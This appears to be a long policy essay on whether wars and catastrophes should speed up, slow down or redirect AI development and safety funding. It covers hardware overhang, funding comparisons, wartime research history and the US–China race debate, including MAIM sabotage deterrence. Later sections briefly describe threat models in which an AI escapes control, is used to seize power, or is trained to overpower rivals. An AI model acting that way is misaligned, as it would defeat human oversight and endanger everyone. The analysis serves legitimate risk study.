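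He wrote partly for negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. In July 2015 he added a note saying that he was less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would reduce suffering, and that he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI. He thought some catastrophes, such as malicious biotechnology, had a significant chance of killing everyone, which would also stop humanity from spreading suffering into space. That chance gives readers who want humanity to survive another reason to prevent such catastrophes, and the note does not affect his argument about war and reckless development.

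Beckstead reached a similar view without Tomasik's ethics. He thought that misaligned superintelligence would be much more likely if less capable scientists built it in a violent world under an authoritarian regime. A commenter on the GiveWell post replied that people and institutions might improve during the extra time. Beckstead answered that a catastrophe might slow social progress as much as technological progress. His best guess was that humanity was on course to be reasonably well prepared, so a major disruption could increase the risk more than it could reduce it.

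The conclusion depends on that judgement about the world of 2015. Someone who thinks today's governments and companies are handling AI badly has less to lose from a change of institutions. The survivors of a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere might also include stable democracies such as Australia. Haydn Belfield, summarising his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*, wrote that the ethical and political systems of a recovered world matter more than the small chance of no recovery.

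If fighting over Taiwan delayed AI by five years, most safety researchers would still be alive and have recent systems to study, so the extra time would be worth more than time that survivors of a collapse spend rebuilding farms. In the worked example, five more years of safety work at the normal pace would reduce a 15% risk to about 9%. The war would have to multiply the risk by more than about 1.6 to cancel that gain. If safety work continued at half the normal pace, a factor of about 1.3 would be enough, and hostility between nuclear powers could plausibly raise the risk by that much.

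War could shrink the leader's advantage. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) presents a rough simulation based on figures from *AI 2027*. In the simulation, an invasion in March 2026, combined with China's theft of a leading American model, reduced the American lead to three months, too little for the careful slowdown that produces the good ending in *AI 2027*. The simulation probably exaggerates how much of the lead would disappear, because it cuts the supply of new chips to the American company but lets the Chinese company's computing power keep growing as before, even though China also relies on Taiwan for much of its compute.

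### Hardware overhang

A delay could also make AI more dangerous by creating a hardware overhang. If chips pile up while research stops, developers can train much larger systems as soon as it resumes, and researchers have less time to study each new level of capability. This is part of what Bostrom feared when he warned that AI might leap ahead after a pause.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engines improved in the meantime, and jet-powered cars then raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend. In the LessWrong discussion of the findings, *Are there examples of overhang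 for other technologies*, a commenter says the American navy may have followed a somewhat similar path between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers did not.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a field that looks blocked, and a pause reduces demand for the technology's main input. The first reason applies poorly to wars, which usually end without a government having to lift a ban. The third may also fail if armies keep buying AI chips while civilian research stands still. It is therefore a little worrying that the best historical example of an overhang came from a war, although that example involved faster cars, which hardly anyone needed.

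The effect depends on what the war disrupts. Suppose again that the world has 100 units of AI compute and adds 100 a year. If a government takes over the data centres for two years while the factories keep running, researchers return to 300 units and could immediately train much larger systems. If the war instead cuts chip production by 90% over the same period, they return to 120 units.

A war over Taiwan would be more like the second case. The Taiwan simulation assumes that the flow of new chips to American AI companies would fall by a factor of 12 to 18. A jump could still come later if researchers learned to do more with each chip during the shortage and many new factories then opened at once. But those factories would take years to build, and other people could see them going up.

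### Protecting research instead of hurrying it

Someone who fears an interruption can also make the research harder to interrupt and easier to restart. These protections lower w or raise r in the inequality, and they don't have to make AI less safe if peace holds.

In the pessimistic case above, with a 20% chance of interruption and a 60% chance of recovery, the unrushed project succeeds 78.2% of the time. A rush that always finishes before any interruption but lowers safety by three points raises that to 82%. Protection that halves the chance of interruption and raises the chance of recovery to 80% gives 83.3%, and a rush would then be worthwhile only if it lowered safety by less than 1.7 points. These figures are also invented, and protection on that scale may be hard to achieve. But partial protection is useful whenever war comes, while rushing gains nothing if war starts before the project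 is finished.

The simplest protection is to keep copies of models, code and data at dispersed sites, which would have spared AWS's customers in Bahrain their losses. But each extra copy of a powerful model is another that could be stolen, and theft could start the race that the company wants to avoid. Safety research is easier to disperse, because researchers can publish much of it openly.

Spare capacity can mean a second packaging plant, stocks of helium and specialised parts, or chips in storage. A packaging plant outside Taiwan would remove one of the worst single points of failure. Stored chips are more of a problem, because a large reserve that developers can switch on at will is itself a hardware overhang. Its owners would need rules for releasing it gradually and would have to follow them even under wartime pressure.

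Knowledge is harder to store than equipment. Beckstead pointed out that science depends on tacit knowledge, which students absorb by working with people who already have it. Manuals printed on durable paper would help survivors without working computers, but they couldn't replace experienced engineers. Training people in several countries before a war and planning how to evacuate them would preserve more of this knowledge.

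The Center on Long-Term Risk essay excludes shelters and other recovery measures from its argument. Tomasik objected that they do nothing to prevent the disorder that follows a catastrophe, and that they may make people less careful to avoid one. The first objection matters less to someone who values recovery for its own sake. The second deserves attention, but the prospect of a few archives surviving is unlikely to make a government more willing to risk nuclear war.

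What to protect depends partly on whether the delay would be a loss. Someone who thinks AI needs more time has little reason to pay for a spare chip factory for the sake of AI progress, though it might be worth having to supply chips for hospitals and telephones. Protecting safety research and the people who do it makes sense whether or not the delay would be a loss, because both will be necessary whenever AI development resumes.

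## Whether money and people should move to the immediate danger

Backup sites and spare factories cost money that could go to preventing the war. After a catastrophe, some people want to hurry AI, but many others think effort should shift from AI to war prevention, defence against disease, or relief for the victims. Relief is appealing because relief workers can name the people they help, while nobody can name a person whom AI safety research has saved. Whether effort should shift depends mostly on who is deciding and what work they would give up, and much less on how terrible the catastrophe was.

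### Whether AI can wait

One reason not to work on transformative AI is that it may be very far away. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) thought superintelligent AI was possible within a century but less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He did not think the possibility excused neglecting war, poverty or disease. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. He preferred to work on easier questions that somebody would have to answer first.

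He also appealed to comparative advantage. He thought there was little worth saying about the Singularity yet, and that other people were already saying it well. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to it, but he thought their work gave everyone else less need to do the same.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. Progress since 2008 supports Yudkowsky on this point, and Aaronson later spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI.

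The argument from comparative advantage still holds despite that mistake, because it doesn't depend on the date. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, agreed that people should divide the labour, but thought there was no time to achieve universal well-being before dealing with advanced technology. He advised people to ask what matters most and where they are best equipped to contribute. Aaronson's version of the argument was weaker than it sounds, because only a handful of people were working on the problem in 2008. His better point was that one more person would have had little useful to say.

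Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to a different complaint in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for their 2025 book. They accept that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats and don't want anyone to ignore them. They think AI stands out because so much of the world's economy goes into making it more powerful. Investors aren't putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses, and companies aren't competing to build ever larger nuclear weapons. If companies were doing that, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the risk of nuclear war would be much greater.

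That is a good reason to expect the danger from AI to keep growing while the public looks elsewhere, but it gives a donor little help in dividing a budget. The page is right that the world can work on several problems at once, but each person has only one career. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a child born in America today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Anyone who believes that has little need to compare causes, but their estimate is far above the 5% and 18% in the expert surveys that McAleese cited.

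### What the next dollar does

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar or hour, usually compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the harm a problem is expected to do. Tractability is how much of that harm extra work would avert, and a problem is neglected if few resources already go to it.

Let D be the expected harm, R the yearly spending on the problem, and e the percentage of the harm that a 1% increase in spending would avert. An extra dollar then averts about

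D × e / R.

Dividing by R captures diminishing returns, since the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI threatens 1,000 units of harm and safety work receives $1 billion a year, while a biological danger threatens 100 units and work on it receives $25 million a year. If e is 0.1 for both, the next million dollars would avert 0.1 units of harm from AI or 0.4 units from the biological danger. The next million would therefore do four times as much good if spent on the biological danger, even though AI threatens ten times as much harm.

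Suppose that an attack doubles the biological danger to 200 units. If nobody else responds, the next $1 million spent on it averts 0.8 units, and the case for moving money there is stronger than before. If frightened governments instead raise spending to $250 million, the next $1 million averts only 0.08 units, which is less than it would avert if spent on AI. In that case, the biological danger is greater than before the attack, but a small donor's money does less to reduce it.

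This assumes that e stays the same, but it may rise after an attack. Officials who ignored a proposal for years may adopt it within weeks. If e doubled to 0.2, the next million would avert 0.16 units even after the governments had responded, and the biological danger would again be the better choice. Someone with a finished plan could therefore do a great deal by acting quickly, but anyone who starts learning the subject after the attack will probably be too late.

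The formula also does not show that people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who cares mainly about people now in danger will give relief work a larger D than someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and no budget figure can settle that disagreement.

### How much money each problem receives

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of the planned spending is for things other than AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share at roughly 75% for these four companies and Oracle. At that share, about $550 billion of the four companies' 2026 spending would go to AI.

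The AI safety donors in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025. They are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, but that includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, has allocated to catastrophic risks of every kind. Many of the figures are best guesses, some taken from job advertisements, and a few grants are counted twice. The figures also leave out what AI companies and governments themselves spend on safety.

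*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that donors gave about $1 billion a year to biosecurity around early 2024. Only about 4% of this went to priorities for preventing a global catastrophe. The researcher, who was under contract to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spent no more than 40 hours on the estimate and thought it was probably right to within a factor of two or three.

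Nuclear risk receives even less. According to *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that gives past totals, donations fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. Individual grants can be small, and Carnegie Corporation of New York lists several between $385,000 and $650,000.

The table compares what $10 million would add to each. The years differ, so the comparison is good only for very large differences.

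| Spending | Yearly sum | What $10 million would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related capital spending of four companies, 2026 | about $550 billion | 0.002% |
| AI safety philanthropy, 2025 | about $570 million | 1.8% |
| All biosecurity philanthropy, around 2024 | about $1 billion | 1% |
| Biosecurity philanthropy for global catastrophes | about $40 million | 25% |
| Nuclear philanthropy, 2021 | $27 million | 37% |

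The four companies expect a profit and would build their data centres without donations. Someone who wants AI sooner because the world is dangerous can therefore achieve almost nothing by donating to capability work, even if the argument for speed is correct.

The case for safety work is separate because companies have less reason to pay for safety research that mainly benefits their rivals or the public, so a gift is less likely to replace money that somebody else would have spent. But a small budget doesn't mean that more money would help, since a field can be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Gan pointed out that no one has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

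Although AI safety philanthropy was only about a thousandth of the four companies' AI spending, it was more than ten times as large as philanthropy for either nuclear risk or catastrophic biological risk. A donor who chose AI safety years ago because hardly anyone else funded it should check whether that reason still applies.

One commenter on the biosecurity estimate thought neglectedness was a useful guide for a funder choosing a field. But Open Philanthropy had already granted $191 million in biosecurity, so he thought it should have been estimating what its next grants would achieve.

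### Whether visible disasters attract enough money anyway

In 2012, the LessWrong post *against "AI risk"* asked why the community worried so much about AI and so little about biological disasters or highly destructive wars. Carl Shulman replied, in part, that governments and donors would fund biosecurity for their own reasons. He argued that most people are about as willing to act against a catastrophe that humanity would survive as against extinction, and he thought a biological catastrophe was much more likely than extinction by disease. With AI, he thought the risks of catastrophe and extinction were close in size.

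Someone especially concerned about extinction should therefore expect biosecurity to receive more money than they would have given it, and should put their own money elsewhere. Shulman added that small outbreaks let societies practise for large ones. He also reported that experts on nuclear winter thought extinction very unlikely even after a global nuclear war.

Spending on biosecurity only partly supports this argument. The American government alone spent about $24 billion on it in 2023. But most philanthropic money goes to vaccine development, disease surveillance and research on how pathogens cause disease. The researcher behind the biosecurity estimate thought effective altruists supplied more than 80% of what donors gave to prevent the worst biological events, so others had not crowded them out, contrary to what Shulman's argument might suggest. The two kinds of work overlap, however,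 because a faster way to make vaccines also helps against an engineered disease.

Nuclear philanthropy fits the argument worse. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest donors, announced that it would leave the field after a final three-year, $30 million programme. Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. That June, Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new donors such as Longview Philanthropy, and wrote that nuclear security would remain highly neglected if donors did no more than fill it. Nuclear war had been in the news every day that spring, but donors had not yet closed the gap, which was small enough for one wealthy person to cover.

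In 2022 effective altruists also had to decide whether to leave large cities. In March the forecasting group Samotsvety published estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum to help people make that decision. It put the chance that a nuclear explosion would kill a person in London during the next month at 24 in a million. For someone with fifty years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours. Moving away for a month could easily mean losing more working time than that. The estimate covered only personal danger, so a person could sensibly stay in London and still give money to nuclear security.

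The Iran war of 2026 doesn't seem to have drained AI safety of money, since Manifund expects nearly every donor on its list to give more this year than last. But we can't tell whether the war had any effect, because we don't know what those donors would have given without it.

### What governments bought after earlier shocks

When governments do move money in a crisis, the effects can last for decades. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised American research during the Second World War. The office grew out of a committee that President Roosevelt set up in June 1940, before the country entered the war. By 1945 it had signed more than 2,200 research contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, on subjects including radar, penicillin and rockets. At the height of the war, the government was funding the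 research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

Gross and Sampat compared places and technologies that received a lot of this money with others that received none. Patenting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. Neither continued government spending in the same places nor later patents by the wartime contractors explains this. New firms and inventors seem to have gathered where the war had concentrated research, and American invention as a whole turned towards electronics and communications.

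This is encouraging for anyone who wants a crisis to produce useful research, but it also means that a five-year emergency can steer a country's research for a generation. We can't tell from patents whether the new direction was better than the one it replaced. Gross and Sampat also caution that today's research system is larger and more global, so similar spending might achieve less now. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, they argue that several of the office's methods remain relevant in a crisis but warn against applying the wartime model everywhere.

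One of those methods affects how much disruption moving people causes. In the First World War, the government had disrupted universities and firms by moving scientists out of their laboratories, but in the Second, the office mostly paid universities and firms to do the work themselves. Many scientists still moved to new central laboratories, such as the one for radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but they worked alongside manufacturers and military users who knew what the equipment had to do.

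American spending on biodefence after 2001 went less well. Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, and within a few years the federal budget for civilian biodefence rose from a few hundred million dollars a year to several billion. In 2005, more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health that the agency was favouring germs of military interest over the ones that make most people ill. By their count, grants for germs of military interest had risen about fifteenfold since the late 1990s, while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by about a quarter. Officials replied that the biodefence money was largely new and had not come out of other research.

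Even if the officials were right about the money, the scientists could still be right that the grants drew researchers away from other work, such as a microbiologist who switches from tuberculosis to anthrax. Having more laboratories handle dangerous germs also gives more people access to them. In 2008 the FBI named a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory as the sender of the anthrax letters, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

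The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart gave a sharper warning in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). By then the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 11. They calculated how many attacks this would have to stop to be worth its cost. The break-even number is

yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the loss that the spending averts).

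The estimate assumes that the extra security measures averted 45% of the losses. On that assumption, the measures would justify their cost only if there would otherwise be about 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, each doing $100 million of damage, the amount assumed for an attack like the failed Times Square car bombing in 2010.

Defenders of the spending can reply that it is meant to stop much larger attacks. By the same formula, if an attack costs $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 11, the spending would pay for itself only if there would otherwise be about 0.8 such attacks a year. That is about 75 times the highest yearly rate implied by Clauset and Woodard's main estimates. For a nuclear explosion that does $5 trillion of damage, the spending would pay for itself if there would otherwise be one every thirty years. Defending the total on these grounds requires believing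 both that nuclear terrorism is that likely and that the measures cut the risk of it by 45%, though many of them were designed for much smaller attacks.

Another reply is that attacks are rare because the spending works. That may be true of the years after 2001, but Clauset and Woodard got similar results from data that ended before the September 11 attacks.

A break-even figure for the whole budget also doesn't show how the measures within it differ in value. Mueller and Stewart judged that stronger cockpit doors, which cost little, were worth the money and that air marshals were not. The first few measures after a shock can be excellent value even if the total spending is wasteful. Governments tend to overspend after a shock because of probability neglect, and a later government may find it hard to cut a programme that has acquired staff and suppliers.

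### What a government should move

A large government can borrow, so it seldom has to take money from AI safety to pay for war prevention or relief. In a crisis it is more likely to run short of senior officials' attention and of people with the right security clearances and technical knowledge. If the same small team handles AI and biological weapons, an outbreak can stop its work on AI even if no one decides that it should.

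A government can protect against this by reserving some staff for dangers that are not in the news and by setting end dates for emergency programmes. It can also make transfers that no donor could. Moving $100 million out of biosecurity would have cut the American biosecurity budget for 2023 by 0.4%, while the same sum would have added almost 18% to AI safety philanthropy in 2025. The comparison shows how unequal the budgets are, but it doesn't prove that the money would do more good in AI safety. Some governments also have military reasons for spending on AI, which belong to a different argument.

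### What a company should move

AI companies own chips and data centres, which are no use for feeding refugees, and employ engineers who know little about negotiating a ceasefire. A company that left AI to work on the immediate danger would waste most of what it has. Companies can more easily change what they do with AI, by giving computing time to vaccine researchers or moving some staff from capability work to safety work.

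Small changes of this kind would outweigh what donors give. One per cent of the four largest companies' capital spending is about $7.3 billion, nearly four times all the giving Manifund expects in 2026. In October, Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. An executive who proposes spending on the public's safety will therefore compete for money with creditors and worried shareholders. But the companies could free some money by slowing the growth of their spending on capabilities.

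### What a donor should move

Donors can move money in a day, but the organisations that depend on it need longer to replace it. If a donor withdraws from an AI safety laboratory to help pay for an emergency response, the laboratory may lose researchers who won't come back when the emergency ends. Toma argued that large commitments over several years let nuclear groups try approaches that small, restricted grants don't allow, and the same is probably true of AI safety.

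Sometimes the best answer is to give more in total. MacArthur Foundation's *Transparency for Accountability* (2026) reports that the foundation paid out about $190 million more than planned in 2025, in response to a crisis among American nonprofits. After governments cut foreign aid, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for causes that GiveWell recommends, mostly to help poor people. It still planned to give far more to work on catastrophic risks. Extra giving now leaves less for later, but a donor who expects the next few years to be unusually dangerous has a reason to accept that.

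Most donors have no endowment and must choose what to fund. They can keep their existing promises and hold back a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, for emergencies. When one comes, they need to find out what other donors are about to do, because those who follow the same advice are likely to move together. In 2025, 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A donor who relies on similar advisers may be giving to a cause that is already well funded, and could do more good by supporting a nuclear group that has just lost its main funder.

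Some grants address both an immediate danger and the risks from AI. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving asked for proposals to prevent and respond to engineered biological threats, partly because AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. A donor worried about both an outbreak and AI could fund that work without deciding which danger is greater.

### What a researcher should move

A researcher who switches fields mainly loses time. Suppose it takes two years to become useful in a new field, and the researcher does nothing else of value meanwhile. If the researcher has twenty years of work left, the new work has to be only 11% more valuable per year than the old to make up for the lost time. If the crisis will last five years, it has to be 67% more valuable, and if it will last three years, it has to be three times as valuable. Most wars would end or change greatly before a machine-learning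 researcher became a good arms control negotiator.

Expecting AI soon makes a career change harder to justify in either direction, because retraining uses up more of the time left to do useful work. Career-change grants can cover living expenses during retraining, but they can't replace that time. A nuclear analyst who would need two years to retrain for AI safety, and who expects the decisive period to last three, should probably stay in her field unless her current work achieves very little.

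Whether people should move depends partly on whether their skills transfer. A software engineer can move from building AI products to protecting hospitals' computers within months, and a biologist can test whether an AI system gives dangerous advice about viruses without leaving biology. Radar is the most encouraging example, because physicists with no military background quickly became useful to the war effort. They had an urgent technical problem that suited their knowledge, and an organisation ready to employ them.

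The choice also depends on which work the researcher would leave. A capabilities researcher who thinks faster progress makes the world more dangerous has a reason to quit even if the new job is only moderately useful, whereas a safety researcher's work may be hard to replace. A safety researcher with rare skills who wants to help the victims of a war will usually do better to keep her job and donate part of her salary.

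## Whether conflict between states justifies faster development

A donor can choose between funding AI and funding a response to the immediate danger, but a government may see better AI as the way for its country to survive that danger. On this view, a hostile world is the best reason to hurry, because the country with the better AI will be safer. Military strategists care more about who gets superintelligence first than about how soon it arrives, which was the concern of the argument from background hazard.

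### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote "Existential Risk and Growth", made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argued that a lead of one to three years could therefore decide a war. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

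He thought the advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed rival, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Aschenbrenner thought China might win the race to superintelligence because it could make adequate AI chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal methods from poorly guarded American laboratories. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because a robotic police force would never rebel.

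He also wanted a lead for safety reasons. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that each generation quickly builds the next. He thought a country two months ahead of its rival could not slow down at that point without risking its lead, while a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to make its systems safer, for instance by stopping for six months. He dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful, because either side could break it and win before the other caught up.

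In the earlier worked example, six extra months of safety work would cut a 15% risk from AI to about 14.3%. If safety research speeds up after AGI arrives as much as Bostrom assumes, the same six months would cut the risk to about 10%. A lead therefore helps safety considerably if research does speed up that much and the leader pauses to do the safety work.

But a country can widen its lead without faster development by guarding its models against theft, which Aschenbrenner considered urgent. His argument supports better security at least as much as it supports faster research.

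American officials have mostly stressed speed. According to MeriTalk, the first of 32 recommendations in the *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies "win this race", and in September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

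American policy has been less consistent than these statements. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, partly because Aschenbrenner expected a much stronger security response than the one that occurred.

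### What being first is worth

A country that races accepts more danger from AI in return for a better chance of being first. How much more danger it should accept depends on how bad it would be if its rival won.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 70% chance of developing transformative AI first at a careful pace and an 85% chance if it races, and that AI carries a 15% risk of existential catastrophe at the careful pace. If a safe victory by the rival would be half as good as a safe victory at home, racing is worthwhile as long as it raises the risk by less than about 6.9 percentage points. If the rival's safe victory would be 90% as good, the limit is about 1.3 points.

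Someone who expects permanent tyranny can therefore justify a good deal of haste, while someone who expects an unpleasant but survivable loss of influence can justify very little. Neither can justify any haste if the rival responds by racing too, because the chance of being first then stays at 70% and the extra danger brings no benefit.

### How a race could bring on the war

AI policy can increase hostility between states, though the strategists treat that hostility as a fact to which policy must respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races may lose, provoke a war, or help create an AI that no country controls.

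Their argument about war starts from the military advantage that Aschenbrenner predicted. A government that expects a rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons within two years has a reason to act while those weapons still work. States have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

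Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over an apparently harmless computing project. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. But a mistaken fear of losing the deterrent could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

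AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. A secret cyberattack could make this mistake worse, because a government may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems no longer work properly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that faster weapons and AI advice could leave leaders too little time to correct an error or use a hotline.

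The danger is more concrete in Taiwan. Many people there believed that the island's chip industry protected it, because an invasion would cut China off from the chips too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that American export controls weaken this protection. The less China can buy from Taiwan's best factories, the less it loses if they stop production. The United States would lose its main source of AI chips, so an attack could slow American AI development and give China time to catch up.

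They think China's incentive to attack Taiwan may be greatest in the next few years. The United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and an attack would achieve less once it does. New chip factories in Arizona therefore make America safer in the long run but could give China a reason to attack before they are ready.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan, and they note China's economic troubles and doubts about its army's readiness. Chinese leaders may also think the excitement about AGI is exaggerated. Still, the argument is a reason to think the risk of war over Taiwan depends partly on AI policy. Selling China more chips might make an attack less attractive, but it would also help China compete, which makes the choice hard for anyone who wants both peace and a large lead.

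### Deterrence by sabotage

If each country can wreck the other's AI project, perhaps neither needs to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centres. Knowing this, the rival would hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not advocating attacks.

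They believe that threatening sabotage is cheaper and less likely to fail than trying to win a race. They also fear that a race would impair the judgement of officials, who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

The threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage would work. Even countries with strong cyber forces have seldom used them to do severe, targeted damage in wartime, and a frontier AI project could use its own systems to find and repair weaknesses. If covert methods fail, a state that still wants to stop a rival's project can only use missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that fires on a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training a dangerous system there.

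Both sides must also understand the rules. A government will hold back only if it knows that its rival considers the project intolerable, which is much less obvious for a training run than for a nuclear missile. AI also improves gradually, so no single event marks when an attack becomes justified.

Even successful deterrence might not last. Better algorithms and chips would let developers reach the same level of AI capability with less hardware and eventually spread the work across many small sites. A long standoff might also encourage each side to train AI systems to outwit and overpower the other, which could make those systems harder to control. But the standoff would give researchers more time, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether it would make AI safer or more dangerous overall.

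The Iran war provides a little evidence that developers may keep building under threat of attack if they think the project is worth the risk. Most construction of large AI projects in the Gulf continued after the Iranian strikes on data centres. But Iran lacked a superpower's arsenal and wasn't trying to enforce a limit on AI, so the war is a poor test of what China or the United States could do.

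### Risking a war to stop AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped to reach the Singularity before terrorists or a nuclear war could prevent it. By March 2023 he had reversed his priorities, writing in *Time* that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wanted an international ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres, and wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to make the ban work.

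Many readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes to enforce a known agreement. His proposal differs from MAIM because the agreement would come first and everyone would know which projects it prohibited.

The ranking follows fairly easily from Yudkowsky's beliefs. Suppose enforcing the ban carries a 5% chance of nuclear war and, as in an earlier example, one such war in fifty would permanently end civilisation. Enforcement then adds 0.1 percentage points to existential risk. It improves humanity's chance of survival if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that, and Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

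The answer changes for someone who cares mainly about people now alive. If a nuclear war would kill a quarter of them, a 5% chance of war raises the average person's risk of death by 1.25 percentage points. If the risk of extinction from AI is put at 5%, the ban would have to remove a quarter of that risk to offset the added risk from war. The ban might not achieve that if better algorithms let developers evade it after a few years.

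A further objection is that the country under attack may not share Yudkowsky's view of AI. It would see foreign bombers destroying its most valuable industry, and it would respond according to what it believed about the attackers, even if they sincerely wanted to protect humanity. The proposal is most defensible if the major powers have already agreed on the danger and the rules, but in that case they are much less likely to need airstrikes.

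### The premises of the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to AGI:

1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. Controlling AGI before anyone else would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
3. A country's security depends greatly on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing or will do so.

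They first accept all four and argue that racing would still be far more dangerous than its supporters admit. An AI might escape control, its owners might use it to seize power, or a rival might start a war to stop it. Rapid change could also break down the institutions that keep societies stable, or people might gradually hand control to AI systems because their competitors were doing the same. Technical work on alignment directly addresses only the danger of an AI escaping control.

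Many of the other remedies depend on laws, negotiations and public agreement, which AI can't speed up much. Racing weakens even technical safety work. A test that reveals a dangerous system is useful only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a close race may be unable to. If development runs twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it.

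Supporters of racing can reply that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but it doesn't follow that the systems should arrive as quickly as possible, because researchers can learn from a powerful system only if they have time to examine it.

The second assumption is weaker than it looks. Advanced AI might let a country dominate a rival that has only today's systems, but not one whose AI is only a few months behind. Military strength also depends on making large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. A rival that falls behind can steal or sabotage the leading model. An intelligence explosion might open a larger gap, but it would also make it harder for any government to keep control of the winning system.

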